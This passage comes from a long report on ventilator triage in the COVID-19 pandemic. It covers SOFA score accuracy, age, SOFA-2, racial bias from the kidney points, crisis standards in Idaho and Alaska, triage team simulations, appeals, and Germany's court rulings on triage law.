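Age predicted death better than SOFA in most of these comparisons, and hospitals always know a patient's age. In the Midwestern study, being ten years older raised the risk of death as much as 2.6 extra SOFA points did. Leaving age out also made SOFA unfair between age groups. Among St Louis patients under 40, SOFA implied a death rate of 13%, but 5% died. Among those over 80, it implied 14%, but 31% died. Adding age largely corrected this and raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.62, which is still poor.

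Hermsen and colleagues therefore want states to put age back into their plans, and they blame OCR's guidance for leading many states to remove it. Persad, the legal scholar who defends survival-based triage, is a co-author. Alabama had promised not to use categorical age cut-offs, which differ slightly from counting age as one part of a forecast. But the Rochester team considers it uncertain whether rules can legally use age.

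Using age also raises a moral objection, since a healthy 75-year-old would lose priority because other people her age often die. Alabama treated people with dementia the same way. The evidence for age is far better than the evidence for any of Alabama's criteria, but it is still evidence about a group. Age is also not always the better predictor. Among Sherak's intensive care patients from before the pandemic, SOFA reached 0.735 and age 0.628. In Rochester, however, where two-thirds of the patients did not have COVID-19, using age still saved more lives than using SOFA. A state that wrote age into its plan because of COVID-19 could have the wrong rule for a disease that mainly kills young adults.

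### SOFA-2

In October 2025, an international group published SOFA-2, the revised score that Lobo and colleagues describe. The group updated the scoring of all six organ systems, using expert opinion and data from 3.34 million intensive care admissions between 2014 and 2023. First-day SOFA-2 scores predicted death in intensive care with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the original score.

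That is a small gain for triage. About 8% of those patients died, so in most random pairs both would have lived. If a hospital used SOFA-2 to choose between two such patients 1,000 times, and everyone it refused died, it would save about three more people than with the old score. The developers tested SOFA-2 on patients who were already in intensive care. The original score was less accurate among people who all needed a ventilator, and SOFA-2 may be too.

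Researchers have been testing SOFA-2 throughout 2026. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, compared it with the original SOFA on each day of the first week in four Swedish intensive care units. Deveci, Boran and colleagues (2026), in *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?*, compared the two scores in sepsis patients at one Turkish hospital. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* reports that SOFA-2 had better specificity in patients with suspected infection, meaning it wrongly flagged fewer survivors as likely to die, and suggests using it to help define sepsis. Other teams have examined how SOFA-2 reclassifies individual patients. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, examined how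 well it works for different demographic groups.

None of these studies was designed to test SOFA-2 for rationing ventilators. The Swedish study comes closest, because plans like New York's require reassessing patients during the first week. But a state that wanted to replace SOFA with SOFA-2 would still need to test it on patients about to be ventilated, using the state's own bands and reassessment rules.

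### Is a weak score better than none?

A hospital could accept all these results and still want to use SOFA, because some patients must go without a ventilator in a shortage, and a score that predicts death slightly better than chance should save some lives. In the Rochester simulation, every SOFA-based rule beat the lottery. But New York's bands were almost useless in St Louis, and its reassessments may have caused deaths in New York City. The case for SOFA is therefore strongest in a hospital that uses exact scores or narrow bands and doesn't take ventilators from patients who are recovering slowly.

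There is much less evidence about the other alternative to a score, a doctor's judgment. None of these researchers asked doctors to predict which of the same patients would survive. A doctor can see a patient's age and whether the patient is getting better or worse, so the doctor's forecast might be more accurate than SOFA. But the doctor might also underestimate a disabled patient's chances. In the pilot test of the Ontario protocol, triage officers often disagreed about patients' categories, which suggests that judgment can be inconsistent. However, the officers were applying a protocol, so the test doesn't show how accurate their own forecasts would have been.

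SOFA's small advantage also makes it much harder for a hospital to argue legally that it needs a criterion that screens out disabled people. Using an unadjusted SOFA score saves 13 more people per 1,000 than a lottery in a severe shortage, and fewer in a mild one. If it saved hundreds more, the hospital would have a strong case for using the score despite its effect on patients like Carla. The case is especially weak when the hospital could correct her score with a phone call.

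## The SOFA score and Black patients

In the largest American studies, SOFA overstated the risk of death for Black patients. The error was small on average, but it makes a weak score harder for a hospital to accept, because patients don't all run the same risk of being wrongly passed over for a ventilator. Black patients are also more likely to have chronic illnesses, so even a perfectly accurate score could give them lower priority.

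### Ranking two groups equally well

Suppose a hospital has 600 patients in two groups of 300. Each group has 100 patients at each of three levels of risk:

| Actual risk of death | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's SOFA score | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Group B's SOFA score | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Everyone in group B has 2 extra points for something that has no effect on survival. Ranking accuracy is 0.69 in both groups, because adding 2 points to everybody doesn't change their order. But among patients with a score of 8, 40% of those in group A die, compared with 20% of those in group B. If the hospital pools the two groups, it will expect 30% of these patients to die, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. Under New York's rules, a group A patient with a 20% risk of death is red, while a group B patient with the same risk is yellow.

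A score can have similar ranking accuracy in every group and still be biased. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) studied two databases of intensive care patients. They found that SOFA's ranking accuracy was about the same for most ethnic groups, but at many scores a smaller share of African American patients died than of white patients.

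### Two large studies

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, used one of the same databases, eICU. They examined 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, of which 16,688 were by Black patients. The median SOFA score was 4 for both Black and white patients. The researchers sorted the patients into several states' priority bands. These are the death rates in the bands from the Pittsburgh model:

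| SOFA score | under 6 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients who died | 2.7% | 10.9% | 26.2% | 47.7% |
| White patients who died | 3.8% | 12.4% | 23.8% | 50.1% |

Black patients died at a higher rate than white patients only in the third band, where the difference could be due to chance. In the top band, Black patients had 35% lower odds of death than white patients in the same hospital. Across the whole scale, the team estimated that Black patients had only 2% lower odds of death than white patients with the same score. This difference shrank but did not disappear when the team adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis.

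Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably allocating resources during crises*, studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of them Black. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, the score wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority category. The paper also gives a figure of 81.6%, which is the share of Black patients in the lower categories who were wrongly placed there, as Ashana's summary, Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources*, makes clear. Only about 12% of Black patients were in those categories, so the figure does not mean that most Black patients were given lower priority.

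Miller's team calculated an even higher figure of 15.6% for the share of Black patients SOFA would inappropriately exclude in a shortage so severe that only the top Pittsburgh band got treatment. To get this figure, they raised the cut-off for Black patients until the average death rate among those let in matched the rate for white patients. This took 2 extra points and let in 2,601 Black patients with scores of 6 or 7.

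But equal averages don't show that the hospital wronged each of those 2,601 people. The study's counts imply that 9.4% of them died, compared with 11.1% of white patients with the same scores. A hospital that treated 1,000 of these Black patients instead of 1,000 of the white patients would therefore save about 17 more people. This bias is a good reason to correct the score. The adjusted cut-off would change the priority of 15.6% of Black patients, but far fewer would die because of SOFA's error.

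### Patients scored during the pandemic

*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) found that Black patients at Yale were more likely than white patients to score 6 or more. A second Yale study, *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021), also found higher scores among Black patients but no significant difference in deaths. Mills, in *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines*, quotes figures showing a wider gap, with average scores of 9.2 for Black patients and 7.5 for white patients. A rule based only on SOFA would have given ventilators to 44% of the Black patients and 54% of the white patients.

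The best evidence of how a state's full triage score would have worked comes from Boston. In spring 2020, six hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators and began scoring intensive care patients under the Massachusetts rules, but they never had to ration. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) later analysed the scores of 498 patients, 79 of them Black, in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. The lowest priority group included 15.2% of the Black patients and 8.1% of all other patients.

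Yet the Boston score seemed about equally accurate for both groups. Its ranking accuracy was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients, and the researchers found no significant miscalibration for either. With so few Black patients, they could easily have missed an error as small as Miller's. Their explanation was instead that Black patients were sicker when they arrived. About 72% of the Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the white patients. The evidence for unequal priority is also weak, since only 12 Black patients were in the lowest group and the difference barely reached statistical significance.

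Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) found no significant link between race or ethnicity and priority when they scored 1,127 patients at two hospitals for *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Algorithm*. Miller's team objected that this study compared only how many patients of each race fell into each priority group, not whether patients in the same group were equally likely to survive. In the example above, that would mean counting how many people in groups A and B were red without checking how many of them died.

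In Rochester, the simulated rules favoured Black patients. With one ventilator for every two patients, the exact SOFA score gave ventilators to 51.8% of Black patients, compared with about 50% under a lottery, according to *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*. An age rule gave them to 59.8% of Black patients and 46.6% of white patients. Most Rochester patients did not have COVID-19. Whether a rule gives Black patients fewer ventilators therefore depends partly on which patients need them, so a state can't assume its hospitals will match Boston or Rochester.

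### Creatinine and chronic kidney disease

SOFA's kidney points are the most likely source of the miscalibration. They depend mainly on creatinine, and Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. The kidney-function formula used for transplants once adjusted for this difference. A man whose usual creatinine is 1.3 mg/dL gets a SOFA point even if his kidneys are healthy.

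Chronic kidney disease also adds points. In Miller's data, 20.4% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of white patients. Patients with kidney disease can have kidney points before they catch pneumonia, just as Carla has points for not speaking.

Miller's team tested each part of the score separately. Among patients with the same kidney points, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death. Ashana's team found that removing creatinine from SOFA reduced the racial miscalibration, which also suggests that the kidney points cause part of it, though they may not explain all of it. Miller's team found the opposite error for platelets, where Black patients with the same points had 9% higher odds of death. The team also suggested that years of hardship might change how the body responds to illness, but had no data to test this.

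### How points for chronic illness add to the gap

Many state plans added points for chronic illness, which is more common among people who have had less money, worse housing and poorer medical care. When Miller's team included chronic illness in the Pittsburgh bands, 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of white patients dropped in priority.

The same illness can count twice. Suppose Grace has end-stage kidney disease and pneumonia, each of which adds 4 points to her SOFA score. Under Pennsylvania's first plan, her SOFA score of 8 would have given her 2 triage points, and the kidney disease would have added 2 more. Her total of 4 would have put her in the orange band. A patient with the same pneumonia and healthy kidneys would have had a SOFA score of 4, which gave 1 triage point and a place in the red band.

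Some of Grace's extra points may reflect a real difference in her chances of survival. But if she developed kidney disease because she couldn't afford treatment for high blood pressure, she would have lost a ventilator because of damage that poor care had already done to her kidneys. Better calibration can't solve this because the forecast may be correct, so planners have to decide whether a hospital should act on it.

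### Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya's proposals

Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya (2021), in *Rationing, racism and justice*, argued that triage rules should not compound earlier injustice in this way. They proposed six possible changes: including more diverse people in the decisions, adjusting the creatinine points, removing those points, measuring kidney function differently, adding weight for disadvantage, or dropping SOFA. They wanted each state to monitor and report whether its rules affected some groups more than others, whatever it chose.

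Their example was a New Jersey directive based on the Pittsburgh model. Douglas White, who developed the model, and Bernard Lo replied in *Promoting equity with a multi-principle framework to allocate scarce ICU resources* (2022). They wrote that their critics had overlooked two of the model's four criteria, priority for essential workers and for younger patients, and that these would probably reduce racial disparities. They also said the claim of harm to Black patients lacked evidence.

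Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya's response, *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance* (2022), cited the studies by Miller and Ashana and pointed out that New Jersey's directive gave points only for SOFA and life expectancy. The directive mentioned essential workers and younger patients as further considerations but gave them no points. White and Lo could be right that favouring the young helps Black patients, as the age rule did in Rochester. But using age as a tie-breaker helps only patients who have already tied, and Grace's kidney points could put her in a lower band before anyone considered her age.

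### What the corrections would cost

If SOFA overstates Black patients' risk of death, correcting the forecast should save lives, because more ventilators would go to people who are likely to survive. The common objection that fairness adjustments lead to more deaths applies more to adjustments that make up for past disadvantage, which can favour someone who really is less likely to survive.

Dropping creatinine is the simplest correction, but it discards useful information about patients whose kidneys have just failed. The invented pneumonia patient with a SOFA score of 8 would lose 2 points and move from yellow to red in New York, even if her kidneys were failing because of the pneumonia. Subtracting only the points she had when well would be more precise, but it requires an earlier blood test, which people with little access to care are less likely to have. Massachusetts compromised by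 limiting the points that chronic kidney disease could add. Hospitals could also measure cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function, but planners would first have to set and test new cut-offs.

Replacing SOFA might improve the forecasts for everyone. Ashana's team also tested LAPS2, a score with a ranking accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SOFA. LAPS2 was also better calibrated, but it still overestimated deaths among Black patients. Adding age to SOFA also helps, partly because Black intensive care patients tend to be younger. In Miller's study, their average age was 57, compared with 64 or 65 for white patients. In the Chicago area, Hermsen and colleagues found that 20.5% of Black patients on life support died, while SOFA implied 23.6% and SOFA with age implied 22.7%. In St Louis, adding age reduced the error only from 1.6 percentage points to 1.4. Adding age corrects some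 of the bias against Black patients, but it brings back the objections to ranking people by age.

The University of Pittsburgh's revised policy, *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021), mainly aims to save lives and promote equitable access. To compensate for disadvantage, it subtracts a point for people from the most deprived areas. Suppose Helen lives in such an area and has a 40% risk of dying in hospital, which gives her 2 points. Ian lives elsewhere and has a 20% risk, which gives him 1. The neighbourhood adjustment lowers Helen's score to 1, so they tie. If a lottery then decides, the hospital can expect 70 survivors for every 100 such pairs, compared with 80 if it always chose Ian.

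Ten more deaths per 100 pairs is a serious harm, though it occurs only when the adjustment changes the order of two patients whose risks are this far apart. Neighbourhood is also an imprecise measure of disadvantage, because a well-paid newcomer to a poor area receives the adjustment and a poor family in a rich area doesn't. In Boston, patients from socially vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores than others, so an adjustment by area might have missed much of the racial gap there.

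Using the neighbourhood only to break ties would cause fewer deaths but help fewer people. Miller's team discussed this and a second option, a reserve system, in which a hospital sets aside some ventilators for patients from disadvantaged areas and ranks them only against one another. Fenton, Willing and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and ethnicity in the ICU*, also consider reserves for intensive care. The number of additional deaths under a reserve system would depend on the size of the reserve and on how sick the patients competing for it were.

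A lottery would avoid SOFA's bias. But in the Boston simulation with the most severe shortage, it led to 88 extra deaths among 244 ventilated patients, compared with 76 under the triage score. In the milder shortage, it led to 23 extra deaths, compared with 8 under the score. The researchers found no consistent benefit for any racial group. Mikell and colleagues describe a simulation in which putting the youngest first saved more Black patients than a lottery did.

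The case for correcting SOFA's kidney points is therefore stronger than the case for adding points for disadvantage, because a state can correct an error in its forecast and still fully pursue its aim of saving the most lives. Some experts think triage rules can't be expected to remedy historical injustice and should only avoid making it worse, but even that standard requires states to fix a known bias. Compensating for disadvantage is still a reasonable choice, but planners who make it should say openly how many fewer lives they expect to save.

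### Old versions stayed in use

Hospitals and states were slow to adopt the corrections. Schmidt and his co-authors found that the Pittsburgh team did not post its revised policy, dated 9 April, online until 14 June 2021. New Jersey still had the older version when they wrote their response. Schmidt and his co-authors suggested requiring hospitals with intensive care units to send their triage rules to HHS, so officials could see which were in force.

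In mid-January 2022, the Omicron wave had filled more than 85% of intensive care beds in 20 states. At least eight states still included SOFA in their public plans, based on a count that was not yet complete. By then, the studies by Miller and Ashana had been available for more than six months.

### The legal limit on using race

A state could correct SOFA most directly by subtracting points from Black patients' scores. Miller's team used different cut-offs by race only to measure the problem, but other scholars have proposed adjusting points in Black Americans' favor. In *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022) examine whether the usual arguments for racial preferences in education and jobs also apply to ventilators and vaccines.

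Even if they do, the law is a serious obstacle. The US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause lets a government treat people differently by race only if it has a compelling reason and the rule is narrowly tailored to that reason. States faced this limit when they rationed new COVID-19 drugs in late 2021. New York told doctors to count "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity" as a risk factor when choosing whom to treat first. The state's reason, quoted in Affordable Care Act Litigation's *COVID Risk Factors*, was that long-standing inequalities had made these patients more likely to become severely ill or die.

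Opponents filed three lawsuits in early 2022. New York argued, as one of its main defences, that the drugs were no longer scarce, so doctors had no current reason to ration them by risk. The courts dismissed *Roberts v. Bassett* because the plaintiffs had not shown that the guidance injured them, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023. The judges therefore never decided whether New York's rule was constitutional.

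Utah and Minnesota had gone further by giving patients points for race in their scoring systems for COVID-19 drugs. Both states dropped the points in January 2022 amid public criticism, before any court ruled on them.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the decision not to hear the New York case, *Roberts v. McDonald*, because the shortage was long over. But in a statement joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, Alito (2023) called the use of race as a proxy for health risk an issue of "ongoing importance". He wrote that if any government rationed treatment by race again, there would be "a very strong case for prompt review" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *If "Any Government Again Resorts to Racial or Ethnic Classifications to Ration Medical Treatment"*). Two justices can't settle the law, but a state that subtracted SOFA points for Black patients would probably be sued.

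A state can avoid most of this risk by changing the kidney points for everyone or by using a measure of neighbourhood poverty. It would need to choose the measure carefully, because the federal Social Vulnerability Index includes an area's minority population among its 15 factors.

Black patients face a different difficulty in challenging an uncorrected SOFA rule, because the rule never mentions race. Weismann and Holder (2021), in *Ruthless Utilitarianism*, examined triage protocols from six states and concluded that these could disadvantage Black patients. But they thought a court might have to decide for the first time whether that counts as illegal discrimination. So a state invites a lawsuit if it corrects the score by race, and may be harder to sue if it leaves the bias in place.

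### SOFA-2 by race and sex

SOFA-2 might have solved part of the problem, since its designers revised the whole score, including the kidney scoring. They did not check how well it worked for different racial groups, so Ellen and colleagues tested it on 64,015 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. Its ranking accuracy was 0.79 for Black patients and 0.77 for white patients, and the difference was not statistically significant.

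Calibration was also similar. Black patients' odds of death were about 10% lower than SOFA-2 implied, and white patients' were about 16% lower, so the score did not overstate risk more for Black patients. Both groups' odds were lower than implied because the hospital had not recorded the race of 14.3% of patients, who died much more often than the score implied. About 14% of those patients died in intensive care, compared with 6% of both Black and white patients. If many of them were Black, the results for Black patients could be quite different.

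SOFA-2 ranked patients by risk of death with an accuracy of 0.77 for both men and women. But women's odds of death were about 13% higher than the score predicted, and men's were about 9% lower. A hospital that rationed ventilators by SOFA-2 would therefore tend to favour women slightly over men with the same chance of survival. Ellen's team cites earlier research on sepsis patients that found a similar problem with the original SOFA score, on which women scored lower than men but did not survive more often.

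These results are encouraging for Black patients, but they don't show that SOFA-2 removed the bias. The researchers did not test the original score on the same patients, and that score may not have overstated Black patients' risk at this hospital either. A state that wants to use SOFA-2 would need to compare both scores in hospitals where the original is known to overstate Black patients' risk.

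## Idaho and Alaska: crisis standards in force

States never put most of the disputed plans into effect. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a review by an HHS information service for emergency planners, counts nine state governments that declared crisis standards. Many did so at the start of the pandemic, when conditions may not have justified it. Idaho and Alaska activated theirs in autumn 2021, when COVID-19 patients had overwhelmed many of their hospitals. Yet Idaho clinicians later told researchers they had chosen between patients on their own, without the triage committees that planners had intended.

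### The two activations

Idaho's health department activated crisis standards for the state's northern hospitals on 6 September 2021 and told the public the next day, as Boone reported in *Idaho enacts crisis hospital care standards amid COVID surge* (2021). The department extended them statewide on 16 September at the request of the state's largest hospital network. Each hospital was to use them as needed and under its own policies, according to KIVI-TV's *IDHW crisis standards of care activated statewide*.

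Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage, Alaska's largest hospital, adopted crisis standards in September 2021, and hospitals in Bethel, Kodiak and Fairbanks followed. The state then activated the standards for 20 facilities on 2 October. *Crisis standards of care are now active for 20 health care facilities* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) lists them.

Idaho's plan resembled the Pittsburgh model. Boone, Samuels and Tanner (2021), in *What are 'Crisis Standards of Care?'*, explain that a patient's priority score depended on how well their organs were working and got worse if they had cancer or another illness likely to shorten their life. If a patient didn't improve on a ventilator within a set period, the hospital was to give it to someone else. Once the state ran out of ventilators, staff were not to attempt resuscitation on any adult whose heart stopped, partly because resuscitation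 takes many people and often fails. Utah had banned blanket do-not-resuscitate orders a year earlier.

Alaska adopted its protocols from Minnesota, according to the Alaska Department of Health and Social Services' *Patient Care Strategies for Scarce Resource Situations* (2021). The protocols covered ventilators and other scarce resources.

### What hospitals ran short of

Reports from both states describe shortages of staff and beds more often than shortages of ventilators. Alaskan hospitals were short of staff and were treating COVID-19 patients who needed unprecedented amounts of oxygen, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska reports 2nd highest COVID-19 hospitalizations tally and nearly 2300 cases* (2021). They also needed dialysis machines, which were hard to staff. In Idaho, some new patients spent days on gurneys while doctors looked for beds, and the systems that pipe oxygen into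 hospital rooms had trouble meeting demand. Idaho activated crisis standards again in three southern health districts in January 2022, this time because of severe shortages of staff and blood.

A ventilator score is little help with such shortages. It can rank patients who need the same machine, but it doesn't show how many patients one nurse can safely care for. It also ranks only the patients a hospital knows about. One Idaho doctor told researchers that a less ill patient in a small hospital four hours away could be "in bigger trouble" than a sicker one in the doctor's own hospital. ASPR TRACIE's review notes that later in the pandemic, news reports more often described rural hospitals that could not transfer patients, and deaths that timely care would have prevented.

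### Did a score cost anyone a ventilator?

Published accounts of the two surges do not appear to identify anyone denied a ventilator because of a score. On the day Idaho's activation went statewide, Steven Nemerson, a doctor at a Boise hospital, said he knew of no patient in the state taken off life support to free the equipment for someone else, but he warned that it would happen. About a week later, a state spokesman said hospitals had not yet used the plan's tie-breakers, according to the Associated Press' *Civil rights complaint targets Idaho health care rationing*.

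Both men spoke early in the surge, and neither could have known about every hospital decision. CIDRAP's *Alaska, Idaho using crisis standards of care over COVID-19* reports that Providence, in Alaska, said it was rationing treatments that included "dialysis and specialized ventilatory support". Some patients there may therefore have gone without breathing support, whether or not anyone calculated a score.

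The lack of recorded refusals is no evidence that the rules were fair. If Idaho's hospitals never used the scores to choose between patients, the surge doesn't show whether doing so would have led to good decisions. Six Boston hospitals at least scored their patients in spring 2020, so researchers could check the results afterwards.

### The complaint about Idaho's tie-breakers

On 22 September 2021, the legal advocacy group Justice in Aging complained to OCR about the plan. Its letter, *Age Discrimination in Idaho's Crisis Standards of Care* (2021), is mainly about age and SOFA's effect on older Black adults. Disability was a smaller issue because, as the letter notes, Idaho had already modified SOFA to address bias against disabled people. The state's Independent Living Council, a disability body, had also helped write the plan.

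If a priority group had more patients than ventilators, Idaho's hospitals were to put children first, then women at least 28 weeks into a viable pregnancy. Next came adults by age band, much as in the Pittsburgh model, and then workers vital to the emergency response. A lottery would break any remaining ties. One age band ran from 41 to 60, so a 60-year-old would rank ahead of a 61-year-old with the same clinical prospects but tie with a 41-year-old.

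Federal rules let a programme use age as a stand-in for another characteristic only if the programme must measure that characteristic to operate normally, age is a reasonable measure of it, and measuring it directly is impractical. Justice in Aging argued that Idaho's rule failed this test. If age stood for the chance of survival, the patient's individual assessment already included it, so the plan counted it twice. Idaho would also have had trouble defending age as a measure of how much of life a person had already had. Age measures that very well, but hospitals could break ties without it, since the state's own list ended with a lottery. The priority for children was easier to defend, because the same rules presume that special benefits for children are necessary.

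The state's spokesman replied that the need for tie-breakers was "expected to be very rare". That is doubtful for any plan with broad priority bands. Most pairs of Rochester patients would have fallen in the same band under New York's plan, so a hospital that rationed this way would often need tie-breakers.

The complaint's argument about race relied on studies such as Miller's. The complaint estimated that SOFA "would apply to" about 1,500 Black Idahoans, but that was roughly the number with a recorded COVID-19 case, and most people with COVID-19 never need a ventilator. Even if the score's error affects few patients, it matters to each of them.

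By 10 November, Idaho had replaced age with likelihood of survival as the tie-breaker, according to AARP Idaho (2021). The change took about seven weeks, compared with fifteen days in Alabama, and crisis standards were already in force when the complaint arrived. The new rule needs a more precise forecast than the score provides, because the score puts tied patients in the same group. Doctors might reasonably use age in that forecast, but only as evidence about survival.

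The Idaho legislature went further in March 2022 with *Idaho Code § 56-1706*, which makes saving the most lives the focus of crisis standards while maintaining equitable access to care. It also bans categorical exclusions and discrimination by age or disability, and calls for individual assessments based on objective medical evidence.

### Rationing without a score

Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023) give the best account of what happened at the bedside in *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, based on interviews with 23 clinicians in four states between December 2020 and December 2021. One Idaho clinician said the hospital never activated its triage committee, so beds went to whoever came first or "was just lucky enough to get that first phone call in". Another had helped write guidelines meant to spread the burden of these decisions, but ended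 up rationing care alone. A third said every patient who wanted resuscitation got at least one attempt, even though adrenaline was scarce and staff had no guidance from above.

Only four of the 23 participants worked in Idaho and none in Alaska, and the researchers found many of them through colleagues. Other Idaho hospitals may have followed the plan more closely. But ASPR TRACIE's review also found that states never systematically required critical care triage, and that crisis care apparently occurred in 15 states with no declaration or specific state action.

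Doctors had rationed informally in the first wave too. *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (Butler, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 61 clinicians in April and May 2020. None said their hospital had moved to crisis standards, but some had been short of dialysis. They shortened sessions, delayed treatment until it was urgent, or chose between patients, typically by age and other illnesses. In one intensive care unit with five or six candidates for dialysis, doctors chose a 35-year-old with no other illnesses.

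Many of these clinicians saw such choices as ordinary medicine. One said that deciding a patient was "clearly not going to make it" was practising medicine, while applying a committee's written criteria to him would be rationing. The patient might go without dialysis either way. But lawyers can read written criteria and researchers can test them, as they did with Alabama's and New York's, while a decision like this may appear in the records only as a clinical judgment. To show that doctors consistently underestimated disabled patients' chances, someone would have to reconstruct who was competing for the machine each time.

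Informal choices can still be good. A doctor at the bedside can notice that Carla is alert although she doesn't speak, which an unadjusted SOFA score doesn't reflect. First come, first served also avoids taking ventilators from patients who are recovering slowly, though it favours people who live near a large hospital.

### Testing triage teams in Washington State

Washington had removed SOFA from its triage plan and intended to rely on teams of experienced clinicians. Butler, Webster and colleagues tested this approach in *Functionality of Scarce Healthcare Resource Triage Teams During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). They ran simulations between December 2020 and February 2021 and analysed 11 of them. Each team had at least two clinicians and someone with experience in medical ethics. They met by video and read short forms about real intensive care patients from a Seattle hospital. The forms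 gave age, serious chronic illnesses and the course of the current illness, but left out race and sex. The team predicted whether each patient would leave hospital alive and assigned the patient to a priority category.

Teams worked quickly, taking a median of 102 seconds per patient and getting through a median of 23 patients in a 90-minute session. But a researcher had already filled in the forms from the patients' charts, and a hospital in a surge would have to find someone to do that.

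Teams predicted the outcome correctly for a median of 71% of patients. The study's other figures imply that the patient survived in about 58% of cases, so a team that always predicted survival would have been right that often. The teams correctly predicted just over half of the deaths, and wrongly predicted death for about a fifth of the patients who survived. In the first eight simulations, a median of 33% of patients in the category for the worst prospects survived, slightly more than the 29% in the next-worst category.

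Agreement between teams was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A patient's priority would therefore have depended partly on which team read her form. After the researchers clarified the instructions and added example cases, three new teams reached 0.67 and were right for 76% of patients. Practice and better instructions may help, but three teams are too few to be sure. The study did not compare the teams' accuracy with SOFA's on the same patients, so it doesn't show whether experienced clinicians predict death better than the score does.

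For *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022) observed all 41 participants, including those in a twelfth simulation, and interviewed 21. Many found it distressing to make triage decisions with so little information, and several chose the more hopeful category when unsure. Some moved patients up or down because of pregnancy or how long they would need treatment, although they had been told to consider only survival. One doctor said the decisions became "clearer, but also colder" as the session went on.

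*Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* describes similar problems among eight Dutch teams from four hospitals. Some teams considered factors outside the national guidelines, and the researchers warned that real triage could harm the people doing it. A team can correct a crude score, but it can also bring back factors that planners deliberately left out.

### Who could appeal, and against what

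Several plans required hospitals to tell families about triage decisions. Under the University of Pittsburgh model, the triage officer and the patient's own doctor were to do this together. Under a plan from the Californian hospital group AHMC Healthcare (2021), staff were to share the results with the patient or family, and a review committee was to handle appeals. A Maryland framework (University of Maryland School of Law, 2021) let the patient, her authorised decision-maker or her doctor request a second review, though one "may not be available" in an emergency. A patient who needed a breathing tube within minutes might get no review before the decision took effect.

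The grounds for appeal were also narrow, since New York's and Pittsburgh's rules let families dispute an error in a score but not the scoring system itself. Planners had good reason to limit appeals, because another patient may die waiting for a ventilator held back during a long one. A hospital can check one patient's facts fairly quickly, but no committee could settle in an hour whether SOFA is accurate for Black patients, which takes data from thousands of people. Planners should therefore hear that objection before a surge, when they can still change the rule for everyone.

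None of these procedures helps a family that doesn't know care is being rationed. In the 2020 interviews, a clinician involved in planning said the hospital had never shared its triage protocol with the whole medical staff. A doctor elsewhere asked administrators for their plan, and they said they had one but wouldn't provide it. Some clinicians avoided mentioning shortages to families. One suggested forgoing dialysis for a man who was likely to die and thought it inappropriate to bring up the shortage, but the family seemed to sense it and became upset.

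Idaho's 2022 law created a patient ombudsman in the governor's office to take calls and complaints while crisis standards are in force (Idaho Legislature, 2022). Families can therefore seek help without hiring a lawyer. But a family told only that dialysis is unlikely to help has little reason to call.

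## Germany: who may make triage rules

No German legislature had written a triage plan that disabled people could challenge, so they challenged the lack of a law. In 2021 the country's constitutional court ordered lawmakers to act, and the federal parliament passed a statute the following year. Doctors challenged the statute, and in 2025 the same court struck it down because only the states had the power to pass such a law.

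### The 2021 ruling

Nine disabled people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court in June 2020, according to Human Rights Watch (2022). They feared that doctors would treat their impairments as frailty or as comorbidities (illnesses a patient has besides the one being treated) and give them lower priority for intensive care. The judges refused an emergency order that July because they saw no specific risk that hospitals would run out of capacity, but they later ruled for eight of the nine in the court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021).

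Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The court held that this limits the state's own actions and, in some situations, also requires lawmakers to protect disabled people from discrimination by others. Triage is one of those situations, because a patient's life is at stake and she can't protect herself. The court usually finds a breach of this duty only if lawmakers have done nothing or their measures are plainly inadequate. On triage, lawmakers had passed only general bans on discrimination, which the court considered too vague to help.

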